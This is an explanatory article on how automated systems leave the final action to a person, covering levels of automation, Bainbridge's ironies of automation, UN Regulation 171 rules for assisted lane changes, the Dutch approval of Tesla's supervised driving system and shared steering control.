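# Keeping the final action with a person: assisted driving, home automation, remote appliances and machine-written code

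## What it means for a person to keep the final action

Many machines do most of a task and leave one operation, the *final action*, to a person. The machine senses, calculates, recommends and perhaps steers, but the result does not follow until somebody confirms it, approves it or presses a button. Engineers have debated how to divide work between people and machines since at least 1951, when Paul Fitts edited a well-known list that credited people with judgement and improvisation and machines with speed and repetition. Inagaki (2003) reprints the list in *Adaptive Automation* and describes its weaknesses. One is that people tire, so a person who does a job better than a machine in the morning may not do it better by night.

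The same division of work now appears in cars, kitchens and software teams. On a motorway, a car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. When its sensors detect a slow lorry in front and a free lane alongside, the car shows a suggested lane change on its display. The driver checks the mirror and confirms, and the car signals and changes lanes. If the driver does not confirm, the car stays in its lane. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rule for such systems, requires the driver's confirmation before a manoeuvre of this kind can start.

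A cook puts a dish in the oven before work and presses a button on the oven that lets it accept commands from a phone. In the afternoon, the cook taps the phone and the oven heats up. The oven does the heating and timing, while the cook does two things, hours and kilometres apart. Only the button press (the *local enabling step*) happens within sight of the oven, and the tap on the phone has no effect without it.

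An AI coding system writes a change to a program, runs the tests and submits the change for review. An engineer reads it and either approves it or sends it back. Until someone approves it, the change sits in a queue and users keep running the old program.

These people differ in how much time they have and what they can see. The driver has a few seconds and can see the road. The engineer may take a day, but sees only the text of the change and some test results, which don't fully show how the program will behave once thousands of people use it. The cook last saw the kitchen at eight in the morning, and the oven won't come on until four.

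### Four arrangements, and what silence does in each

The quickest way to tell such designs apart is to ask what follows when the person does nothing.

Sometimes the machine only advises, and the person acts. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that calls out an instruction such as "climb" when another aircraft is on a converging path. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction when they are certain it is wrong. As Inagaki points out, the system cannot move the controls. If the pilots do nothing, the aircraft stays on its present course, which is dangerous if the instruction was right.

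When the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to confirm it, as with the lane change and the code, nothing changes if the person doesn't respond, here too. But once the person confirms, the machine does the work, and the person doesn't have to touch the wheel or type any code.

A person may instead enable the machine beforehand, or hold a control while it runs. Once a cook has pressed an oven's enabling button, the permission stays in force if the cook does nothing, and the oven will respond to a command hours later. A *hold-to-run control*, however, stops the machine when the person lets go. For example, some cars park themselves while the driver stands outside with a finger on a phone screen, and they halt when the finger lifts.

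Finally, the machine may act while the person keeps the power to override it. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control steer and brake continuously. The driver can intervene with the wheel or the pedals, and not intervening counts as consent.

A design is *human-in-the-loop* when the machine cannot complete the task unless a person acts. Advice, confirmation, hold-to-run controls and enabling steps all meet this definition, although a person may complete an enabling step long before the machine acts. A power to override does not meet it, however closely the person is watching. The difference matters most when attention lapses. Missing a request to confirm a lane change leaves a driver behind a lorry for some minutes, but failing to override in time may cause a collision. Most products combine these arrangements. For example, a driver may confirm lane changes but otherwise supervise a car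 that steers without confirmation.

### From approval to veto

Much of the vocabulary on this subject comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and it led to a ten-level scale of how an operator and a computer can divide a decision. The table below paraphrases Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, which Inagaki reprints. The right-hand column adds what each level implies when the person stays silent.

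| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists every option | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
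| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it, the computer, so decides | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action has already happened |

The dashboard can be almost identical at levels 5 and 6, with the same computer making the same proposal and the person having the same button. But if a driver doesn't press the button because they are asleep, distracted or undecided, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

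Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, tested an approval version and a veto version in a driving simulator. Forty people each rode in an automated car that came up behind a queue moving at 20 km/h, while traffic in the next lane passed at 60 km/h. In the approval version, the car would overtake only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds. Thirty-six pressed it, two overtook manually, and two did nothing. In the veto version, the car announced that it would overtake in six seconds unless the driver pressed the button. Fifteen pressed it to stop the manoeuvre, and 25 let the car proceed. Most of the fifteen had approved the same manoeuvre on the other drive, so people chose differently when the car announced the manoeuvre than when it asked for approval. Drivers also trusted the veto version less, explaining that six seconds is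 very little time to judge whether to cancel when faster cars are coming past.

That result partly supports approval, but Muslim and colleagues also tracked where the drivers looked. Everyone who changed lanes by hand checked the mirror for at least two seconds first. Eleven of the 36 who pressed the approval button had not checked it at all, compared with six of the 25 who let the car overtake in the veto version. The average time gap to the neighbouring car was shortest in the approval version, at 0.47 seconds, compared with 1.12 seconds when drivers received no suggestion and mostly overtook by hand. The recommended gap is three seconds. Nobody crashed, the simulated road was straight and dry, and the computer timed the automatic manoeuvres, so these figures are weak evidence about accident rates. They do show that people can approve an action without scrutinising it, even during a ten-minute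 drive.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a veto. Muslim and colleagues treat level 6, where the person can veto the machine's action, as the outer limit of human-centred design, since the person can still stop the machine. Level 6 falls outside human-in-the-loop as defined above, because the machine can finish the job with nobody awake. The scale also has no level for an enabling button or a hold-to-run control, where the timing of the person's action matters as much as its content. Critics add that a single scale makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control, which it need not be.

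### Which part of the task the machine performs

A single number is also crude because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage. Radar gathers information. A screen in a nuclear control room analyses information when it plots where the pressure is heading. An expert system that names only the most likely fault does part of the deciding. A photocopier carries out the action when it sorts and staples pages, after a person has chosen the settings.

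In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car gathers and analyses information, selects the manoeuvre and, once the driver approves, carries it out. An airliner's collision-avoidance system does as much of the first three stages, but the pilots fly the manoeuvre, such as a climb, themselves. In both cases a person "keeps the final action", although the driver only has to approve it.

The early stages affect the final action because they determine what the person knows when they act. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but the alarm bell does not sound until the aircraft reaches a set height, for instance 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. The designers judged that an immediate alarm would do more harm than good, and they may well have been right. Still, during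 those seconds the crew makes decisions using information that the designers have filtered. A driver who relies on the display without looking in the mirror also acts on filtered information.

The acting stage is not always best left to people either. When a Boeing 757 approached high ground near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a warning sounded and the pilots began the escape manoeuvre immediately. But they did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically at full thrust could have prevented the accident, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake at once. This is one accident seen in hindsight, and a designer cannot foresee every such contradiction. Still, the crew had the right warning and made the right decision, and the failure came in carrying out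 the action, which was under their control.

### The driving levels

Cars have their own scale, and its numbers do not match Sheridan and Verplank's. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering society's standard, runs from no automation (Level 0) through driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3) and high (4) to full automation (5). A driver-confirmed lane change in a Level 2 car, for example, is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The important break in SAE's scale is between Levels 2 and 3. According to a chart for general readers (SAE, 2021), people using features up to Level 2 are driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and people using features from Level 3 upwards are not, even in the driver's seat. At Level 3 the person must still take over when the car requests it. The levels describe a person's intended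 role, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, a proposal for automation that adapts to risk, complain that the levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities.

### What automation leaves to the person

Three terms describe how people go wrong in these roles. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The simulator drivers who approved an overtaking manoeuvre without looking in the mirror may be an example, though perhaps people are also less careful when the traffic is not real.

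*Loss of vigilance* is the decline in a person's attention while watching something that rarely changes. Drawing on laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people can sustain attention in these conditions for only about half an hour.

A person is *out of the loop* when a machine has run a task for so long that the person can no longer take over, either because they don't know the current state well enough or because they have lost too much of the skill. Researchers have proposed intermediate levels of automation as a remedy, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a test of these levels on a simulated control task.

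Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, connected these failings in a paper on process plants and flight decks. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

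Taking over from an automated system is hard for someone who rarely controls it by hand. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a year watching screens may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall well only what they use often. A good decision also depends on a feel for what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. An operator who must step in suddenly has none of this, when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

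Human monitoring is also unreliable. Alarms can compensate for lapses in attention, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The paper's central paradox is that automation gives people a task that is possible only for someone who is already in control. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do.

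Most of this is reasoning from studies of vigilance and skill, with little direct measurement of automated plants, and it concerns trained professionals. The difficulty is probably worse for drivers, who get no simulator practice and no shift handover. It is smaller for the engineer reviewing code, who can stop and think, and barely affects the cook, who needs no special skill to see whether there is a tea towel on the hob. The objection about checking a machine that is better than its checker is still as strong, and it applies most to code review.

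Bainbridge still saw a role for people when there is time to work out what is happening, provided they practise. But where shutting down is simple and cheap, she argued, the machine should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

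### When the last step adds safety

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a machine proposes a harmful action in a fraction *p* of cases. The person refuses a harmful proposal with probability *d*, and mistakenly refuses a sound one with probability *f*. If a harmful action costs *H* and a needless refusal costs *C*, the person's step reduces the expected harm when

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

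For the oven, *C* is a late dinner and *H* may be a fire, so requiring the cook's approval is worthwhile even if the cook is rather inattentive. The case for requiring human approval is much weaker for the collision warning, because a needless refusal can itself lead to a collision.

But *d* is not fixed. If one proposal in ten thousand is harmful, a person who confirms ten a day will meet a harmful one about once in three years, after thousands of harmless approvals. Research on vigilance suggests that *d* will be low by then. The value of *p* can also rise, because a manufacturer that relies on the driver to catch mistakes may release a system that makes more of them. A person's ability to refuse therefore does not by itself add safety. Whether it does depends on what the person can see, how much time they have to decide, what the system should do if they don't respond, and whether it asks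 so often that they approve without checking.

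## Who starts a lane change: the driver's command, the driver's confirmation or the car

UN Regulation No 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024, sets out in detail what a car must do when its driver does not respond. It covers cars, vans, lorries and buses with a *Driver Control Assistance System* (DCAS), its name for a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed together while the driver supervises. A manufacturer submits a vehicle to one country's approval authority, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, 61 parties apply it.

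UNECE starts from the premise that these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". It accepts that a car may not manage to obey every country's traffic rules when it proposes or starts a manoeuvre, and it relies on the driver's involvement to compensate. When the driver commands the manoeuvre, the car does not have to ensure that it is legal. So the driver is there to read the road signs as well as to catch failures. Yet the same introduction acknowledges Bainbridge's problem, warning that the better a system works, the more its driver will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

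The rules also differ in strength. Where UNECE writes that a system "shall" do something, the car must do it in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" means that the car should generally do it but may fail in difficult conditions. For example, a car must never propose crossing a lane marking that traffic must not cross, but it only has to aim to avoid proposing anything a road sign forbids.

### Three ways past a lorry

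In this regulation, a *manoeuvre* is a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or its direction of travel, so staying in lane and slowing down behind a lorry need no permission. Connected movements with one purpose, such as a lane change and the turn that follows, count as a single manoeuvre, so one confirmation can cover them all.

However a lane change starts, the car needs sensors that reach far enough ahead, to the side and behind. The car may not begin the lane change while it is warning the driver to pay attention, or when it detects a risk of collision on its intended path.

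Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h behind a lorry on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, and another car is approaching from behind in the next lane at 130 km/h.

In a *driver-initiated* manoeuvre, the driver decides to overtake and tells the car to do it. UNECE requires the driver to give an explicit command without a prior request from the car, and the car may start the manoeuvre only when it is safe. If the driver gives no command, the car stays behind the vehicle ahead.

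In a *driver-confirmed* manoeuvre, the car proposes to overtake. It needs a justifiable reason, in this case the slow lorry, and it may not propose overtaking if it knows that other drivers would have to brake unreasonably or swerve. The proposal needs its own visual signal and must leave the driver enough time to answer. If the driver does not answer, the car stays behind the lorry.

Even a yes does not settle the matter. Before pulling out, the car has to check that

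- nothing is blocking the space it wants to move into;
- the reason for overtaking still exists;
- it will be able to settle into stable control in the new lane;
- it expects to finish before it comes to a standstill, unless stopping is necessary to navigate safely or give way;
- the new lane is within the operating limits that the manufacturer has declared.

If the lorry leaves at an exit while the driver is reaching for the button, the confirmation no longer counts for anything.

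In a *system-initiated* manoeuvre, the car announces that it will overtake and then does so unless the driver objects. Under the original text, the car was to give at least three seconds' notice where possible. In three seconds, the car approaching at 130 km/h gains 33 metres on the one behind the lorry.

All three forms share a rule about the car coming up behind. Its driver should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the distance between the two cars must never fall below what the overtaking car covers in one second. The rule allows a short delay, *A*, before the approaching driver starts to brake. If *v* is the overtaking car's speed and Δ*v* the difference between the two speeds, the smallest permissible gap at the start is

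Δ*v* × *A* + Δ*v*² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1 second.

The delay *A* is 0.4 seconds if the overtaking car's sensors have seen the approaching car's full width for at least a second while the overtaking car drifts towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. Here *v* is 25 m/s and Δ*v* is about 11 m/s, so the gap must be at least 50 metres, or 61 metres if the delay is 1.4 seconds. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the car must assume that one is just beyond their range and travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. A car whose rear sensors reach only 40 metres therefore cannot start this manoeuvre.

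The approaching driver covers fifty metres in 1.4 seconds, less than half the recommended three. For driver-confirmed lane changes, UNECE adds that the car should aim not to make the approaching driver brake unless the traffic requires it. The driver changing lanes still has plenty to judge in the mirror.

If the car proposes a lane change and makes it only once the driver confirms, the driver is approving the action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the car starts the lane change itself and the driver can veto it, that is level 6. A lane change that the driver commands fits the scale badly, because the driver makes the whole decision and the car carries out nearly all of it.

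The regulation does limit the veto form, because the car may not begin a manoeuvre when it detects that the driver has disengaged. Under either form, a driver who is asleep or reading a phone therefore blocks the manoeuvre, provided that the monitoring works. The two forms still differ when the driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else, or is undecided. In that case, a car that proceeds unless the driver objects will overtake the lorry, while one that needs confirmation will stay behind it.

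### How system-initiated manoeuvres became legal

By 2024 UNECE had named the system-initiated lane change and set the three-second notice, but the paragraph meant for its requirements contained only the word "Reserved". A later supplement to the original text removed the remaining references so that nobody would misread them as permission. All 41 parties present voted for the supplement.

By then a separate set of amendments, the 01 series, had allowed cars to start manoeuvres themselves. The United Nations (2025) declared it binding from 26 September 2025, after no party had objected for six months. The Spanish text, published in the official gazette BOE, lets a car start a manoeuvre only on motorways and their slip roads, and only while it requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The same amendments let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but a car in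 that mode may not start a manoeuvre itself.

The 01 series also requires that the driver have enough time and an easily accessible way to reject the manoeuvre. After a refusal, the car may not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. It may not start any manoeuvre if, in the previous seven seconds, it has told the driver to look at the road.

The three-second figure is gone, and the car should instead aim to give the driver enough notice to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic, given the manoeuvre's complexity and the number of other road users nearby. Dropping the number may be sensible, since drivers in the simulator found even six seconds short, but it leaves each approval authority to judge what is enough. The car must also show whether its current mode allows it to start manoeuvres by itself or requires it to wait for the driver.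 Otherwise, a driver could easily mistake a veto system for an approval system.

The 01 series also adds a check on where the driver is looking. After the driver confirms a manoeuvre, the car should aim not to start it unless it has also detected the driver looking in a suitable direction. If the system initiated the manoeuvre, the car must not start it without detecting this. In the simulator experiment, some drivers in both the approval and the veto version let the car overtake without checking the mirror. A car built to the 01 series should have held back in most of these cases, if its sensors worked.

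Using a glance at the mirror to confirm a lane change blurs the line between approval and veto. The car cannot complete the change unless the driver looks, but a driver may look out of habit without agreeing to anything, and the car cannot distinguish a habitual glance from a considered one.

In January 2026 GRVA, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, adopted a draft 02 series of amendments to UN R171 and sent it on for a vote in June. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the draft would let cars start manoeuvres on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and on other roads while they are on it. Drivers in towns would therefore no longer have to approve a manoeuvre before the car starts it, but could still stop it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists tighter monitoring of drivers and compulsory reports to the authorities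 on safety-critical incidents among the other changes.

Delegates kept adjusting the conditions for hands-off driving until shortly before the vote. They added a category called a "highway-like road", which GlobalAutoRegs describes as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no level crossings, pedestrian crossings or junctions on the same level. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel there too. GlobalAutoRegs notes that from 1 September 2029, countries no longer have to accept approvals under the older rules for cars that allow this.

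The parties adopted the 02 series at their June session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UNECE notifies the parties after a vote, and they then have six months to object. The session opened on 23 June, so the 02 series cannot take effect before 23 December 2026. In early December, the 01 series is still the most permissive version in force.

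### The dispute over the 2026 amendments

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, objected within days of the January decision. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that more capable systems turn drivers into passive supervisors, a job that people do badly. The main safeguard checks that the driver is looking ahead, but a driver can do that while thinking about something else. The driver remains fully responsible in law and may have to step in within a split second after a long period of watching. ETSC also complains that Europe has no central agency to investigate crashes with these systems, whereas American manufacturers must report such crashes to a national authority that can order recalls.

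The point about attention is hard to dispute, because UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to the 2024 text that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road. This limit matters more as confirmation disappears. A confirmation request at least prompts a driver whose attention has wandered, whereas the driver can miss an announcement, and the car then treats the failure to object as consent. The compulsory incident reports address part of ETSC's complaint about oversight, though they go to the authorities that approved the cars.

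According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring DCAS too close to automated driving. The distinction between assisted and automated driving determines whether the person in the driver's seat may stop supervising.

Before UNECE extended the regulation again, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The 01 series had then been in force for less than four months. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new series adds uses and does not repair safety faults in the last one, which describes the process fairly but does not answer the question. The working party's own chair then said that the regulation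 should improve safety and that safety data from any delegation would be welcome, which suggests that delegations had provided little.

Supporters have mostly emphasized the benefits to industry. The European Commission recommended voting for the whole June package, which covered dozens of vehicle rules, arguing that common rules encourage technical progress, bring economies of scale and keep the European market from splitting up. It mentioned safety only as one of several EU policies the package fits. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, helped develop the original regulation and welcomed it as an advance in safety and automation.

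There is a better argument for system-initiated manoeuvres than the one the Commission used. In the simulator, drivers who pressed the approval button were no more likely to have checked the mirror than drivers who let the chance to veto pass, although the groups were small. If having to confirm a manoeuvre does not make drivers check the mirror, a rule requiring the glance itself may protect people better than one requiring the button press.

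This is a persuasive argument for detecting the glance, but a much weaker one for dropping the confirmation, since a car can require both. Waiting for an answer does little harm on a motorway. The case for waiting is less clear in a town, where a car that waits for confirmation at every turn may hold up traffic or lead its driver to press the button without thinking.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

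On 10 April 2026, while UNECE was still debating hands-off manoeuvres on motorways, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. The car steers, brakes, accelerates, handles junctions and changes lanes under the driver's supervision. Drivers need not hold the wheel, even in towns, where the 02 series would still require their hands on it.

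Regulation 171 alone could not support such an approval, so RDW combined it with an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Article 39 lets a member state approve technology for which no common rules exist yet, as heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. The approval is provisional and applies only in that country, but other member states may recognise it individually, or a committee of all 27 may extend it to the whole EU. Ford had already used Article 39 for its hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise.

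Under RDW's conditions, the driver remains responsible and must be able to take the wheel immediately. Sensors monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take over. The car warns an inattentive driver, who temporarily loses use of the system if the inattention continues. RDW also requires Tesla to report on the system's performance every month instead of every year. The approval covers only the European software, which RDW says is not comparable with the American version.

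The evidence behind the approval is extensive but hard to interpret. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, reported 1.6 million kilometres of driving on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in the Dutch parliament in June, adds that the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data. RDW became more cautious between April, when it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and June, when it called it "at least as safe".

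A Reuters investigation questioned the comparison Tesla relied on. According to The News International's summary, *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, Tesla's own engineers drove the cars with FSD, while ordinary owners drove the cars without it. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the FSD sample was far too small to compare crash rates. Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and use of the indicators, some of which the researchers considered poor signs of danger. RDW could verify that these figures were accurate, but they would still compare engineers with ordinary owners. That is a serious weakness for a system whose safety depends on supervision, because a professional tester watches the road more closely than an owner driving home from work.

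Experience since the approval does not settle the matter either. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but it averages only 600 kilometres per car, so most owners were still new to the system and had had little time to become complacent. Deaths on Dutch roads run at roughly five per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving over the same distance would produce about 0.1 deaths. The absence of deaths therefore gives almost no indication of whether the system is safer or more dangerous than unaided driving.

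Officials elsewhere had mixed reactions. According to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, a Swedish investigator was surprised that the car could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. A Danish official was impressed by how well the car handled rush hour in Copenhagen. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was still assessing the system in June, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions, but Finland has since approved it.

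Twelve European countries now permit the system. Cook, in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*, lists the Netherlands, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Slovenia and, most recently, Italy. Together they have close to 30% of the EU's population. Cook also reports that testers in Belgium saw the car speed through 30 km/h zones and try to pass cyclists illegally. These individual observations don't show how often such errors occur, but UNECE expects an attentive driver to correct errors of this kind.

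Tesla has made concessions to win over the larger countries. It cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and it changed the system's name in Europe from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. Stol.it's *Tesla verabschiedet sich in Europa vom Namen „Full Self-Driving“* reports that Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, then backed approval across the EU, on condition that drivers remain fully responsible. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the committee will not vote before December 2026.

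## Steering together with the car and overriding it

Between lane changes, a Level 2 car keeps steering unless the driver overrides it. When the driver turns the wheel, the car's response depends on how the manufacturer has divided the steering between car and driver.

In *traded control*, the driver and the system take turns steering, and the system stops steering when the driver turns the wheel. In *shared control*, both apply torque (turning force) to the wheel at once, and the car follows the combined torque. Engineers call this *haptic shared control* if the driver can feel the system's torque through the wheel. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished traded from shared control in their 1978 report on undersea vehicles.

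Suppose a driver passing a lorry that is close to the lane line wants half a metre more room. Under traded control, the first nudge of the wheel switches off the lane centring. The driver steers past alone and may then have to switch it back on. Under shared control, the lane centring stays on while the driver steers against it, and the car drifts back to the middle of the lane when the driver relaxes. The risk with traded control is that a driver may let go of the wheel, wrongly thinking the system is back on, while with shared control the driver may have to push against a system that is steering somewhere else.

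### How the torques add up

A simple law for shared control is

*T* = *D* + *K* × (*g* − *w*).

*T* is the total torque on the wheel. *D* is the driver's torque, which a sensor on the steering column can measure, as in the racing simulator used in *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025). The system steers towards the angle *g*, and *w* is the wheel's actual angle. The *gain*, *K*, is the torque the system adds for each degree of difference between the two angles. It works like the stiffness of a spring, so the further the driver turns the wheel away from *g*, the harder the wheel pushes back.

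On a straight road, *g* is zero. The driver wants to hold the wheel 5° to the left to move away from the lorry. If we ignore friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, the wheel stays still when the two torques cancel, so the driver must apply a torque of *K* × 5°.

With a low gain of 0.2 newton metres per degree, turning the wheel 5° against the car takes 1 newton metre of torque. On a wheel 40 cm across, that is a force of 5 newtons at the rim, about the weight of half a litre of water, so the driver can easily override the car. With a high gain of 3 newton metres per degree, the same 5° takes 15 newton metres, or 75 newtons at the rim. A driver who pushes with only the original 5 newtons turns the wheel by a third of a degree, and the car stays in the middle of the lane.

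A high gain therefore helps when the driver makes a mistake, such as drifting towards the lorry while looking at a phone, but does harm when the system makes one, because the driver then has to overpower it. A low gain is easier to overpower but does less to correct the driver. It may also be too weak to hold the car in a bend, where the tyres pull the wheel straight, unless the driver helps. A system that needs this help is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, whereas one with a high gain can finish the bend with nobody's hands on the wheel.

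The same formula describes traded control if *K* falls to zero as soon as the driver's torque passes a threshold.

### What the rules require

Under Regulation 171, a driver must be able to override or switch off the system safely at any time. UNECE lets the system stay active during an override if the driver's input has priority. Its 2024 text treats the pedals and the wheel differently.

| What the driver does | Immediate effect | When assistance resumes |
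|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | The driver takes over the speed | Only after a separate action by the driver |
| Accelerates harder than the system | The driver takes over the speed | Automatically, within the system's current maximum speed |
| Turns the wheel | The driver takes over the steering | The override rule sets no condition, and the system may allow small corrections, such as steering round a pothole |

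The difference between the pedals makes sense. A driver who brakes has often seen something the system missed, so it would be dangerous for the car to speed up again as soon as the driver's foot lifted. Pressing the accelerator usually means the driver wants a short burst of speed. UNECE similarly bars the car from setting off again after an emergency stop until the driver does something.

Overriding the steering must not take more than 50 newtons of effort. On the 40 cm wheel, that is a torque of 10 newton metres. The high-gain system in the example would exceed the limit at 5°, unless its software reduced the torque when the driver kept pushing. The rule only limits how strongly a system may resist, and does not require either traded or shared control.

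The driver must also be able to control the car's steering when something fails, allowing for the time needed to react. Manufacturers can achieve this by limiting how hard the system steers, but the driver still has little time. In ordinary lane keeping, UNECE generally allows a car's sideways acceleration to reach 3 m/s² and to build up at 5 m/s² per second. A faulty system that steered up to those limits would move the car about 0.8 metres sideways in the first second. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has only 0.85 metres on each side.

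### Do drivers steer more if the system stays on?

With so little time, it helps if the driver already has their hands on the wheel and is willing to use them. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, examined whether the design of the steering affects this. Two of the four authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which paid for the study and is funded by American insurers. The team surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation, about 315 each for Ford, Nissan (including Infiniti), Tesla and General Motors (GM).

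At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while the Tesla and GM systems stopped centring the car. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Tesla drivers then had to switch the system on again. GM's system could restart by itself, but only after the driver had returned the car to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay. In all four makes, pressing the accelerator interrupted the system temporarily and pressing the brake switched it off, much as UNECE requires.

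Each owner watched three videos filmed from a car of their own make, with the system on. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer running along the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer first swerved in and out of their lane. The owners then said whether they would steer to one side and how many hands they would have on the wheel. The table compares Ford and Nissan owners with Tesla and GM owners, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

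| Scene | Would steer to one side | Would have no hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely (3% to 77%) | No clear difference |
| Pickup along the lane line | 26% more likely (8% to 45%) | 40% less likely (9% to 61%) |
| Pickup that had swerved | 29% more likely (12% to 46%) | 48% less likely (22% to 67%) |

The percentages in the right-hand column sound larger than they are, because few people in any group would have kept their hands off the wheel. In the swerving scene, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said they would, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. The difference in steering involves more people. A third of Tesla and GM owners said they would have moved to one side, compared with 44% of Ford owners and 41% of Nissan owners.

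Most owners of each of the four makes believed that their system stayed on while they steered. Most Tesla and GM owners were wrong about this, yet they were less willing to steer than the other owners. Mueller suggested to IIHS that drivers become reluctant to intervene when they have to keep reactivating the system. That would explain how a design can shape drivers' habits even when they don't understand it.

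It remains a guess, because the survey participants only watched a video of about half a minute and said what they would do, without having to steer past a swerving trailer themselves. People who like to steer may also choose different makes of car. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how owners said they would steer without the system and for how often they drove hands-free, but this cannot remove every difference between the groups. With only two makes in each group, some other feature of the cars could also be responsible.

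The survey did not cover how hard the wheel pushes back either. Some systems that stay on resist so strongly that owners complain of fighting them. Some manufacturers have responded by making the resistance strong at first and letting it fade quickly as the driver keeps turning, which means that *K* in the formula falls during the turn.

### Catching a silent failure

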